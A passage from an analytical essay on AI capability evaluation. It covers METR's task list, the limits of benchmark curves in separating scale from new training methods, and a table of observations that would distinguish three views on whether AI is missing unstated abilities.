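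METR's list is a good sign because it turns unnoticed assumptions into things people can test. It also shows how people come to notice what AI lacks. METR included tasks that depend heavily on judgement after models had become very good at tasks that don't, much as people began to worry about continual learning once models were otherwise expert. The next missing ability may become obvious only when models have good judgement. Passing every existing test would therefore be weak evidence that AI lacks nothing, unless the tests included large pieces of real work that nobody had simplified for testing.

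Designing a good evaluation partly means noticing what earlier evaluations left out. Models failed to do this for METR, which suggests that, for now, people can't rely on them to find the gaps in the list.

Benchmark scores also reveal little about why performance improved. Franco, Davoudmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Has Progressed Over 70 Years*, suspect that benchmark curves can't show whether the recent acceleration is "a change in kind or a change in budget". The first and third positions differ on this point. METR's horizons began to grow faster in 2024, when reasoning models appeared, but the curve can't show whether Amodei or Demski is right about how new those models' training method was.

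### Observations that would separate the positions

Some observations would favour one position over the others:

| What to watch | Nothing is missing | Unstated ideas are missing | Research will soon supply them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizons on real work compared with benchmarks | The gap narrows with more scale | The gap persists or grows | The gap narrows after a new method |
| Open-ended research tasks | Later models improve steadily | Scores stay low, whatever remedies developers try | Scores jump after a new method |
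| New concepts from AI | Other researchers adopt many | They adopt very few | They adopt few until a new method arrives |
| Learning on the job | Notes and long context windows are enough | Known forms of continual learning help only a little | Continual learning closes most of the gap |

To tell the first column from the last, a developer would have to train two models on the same data with the same computing power, using the new method for only one of them. Companies probably run many such comparisons and publish few of them. If the older method caught up when given ten times as much computation, the new method would only be a way to save computation. If the older method showed no sign of catching up, the developer would have good evidence that it had been missing something.

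The middle column will take longer to judge, because a shortfall that has lasted a few months might close in the next few. The rate of progress on other tasks gives a rough idea of how long to wait. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will be about ten times as long by November 2027, and the best models will complete tasks that take a person ten working weeks. If METR's researchers still found no AI-designed evaluation useful by then, after developers had deliberately trained models on such work, it would be much harder to believe that scaling alone was closing the gap. If the researchers had begun to use several such evaluations, and no developer had changed its methods, TsviBT's position would lose one of its better pieces of evidence.
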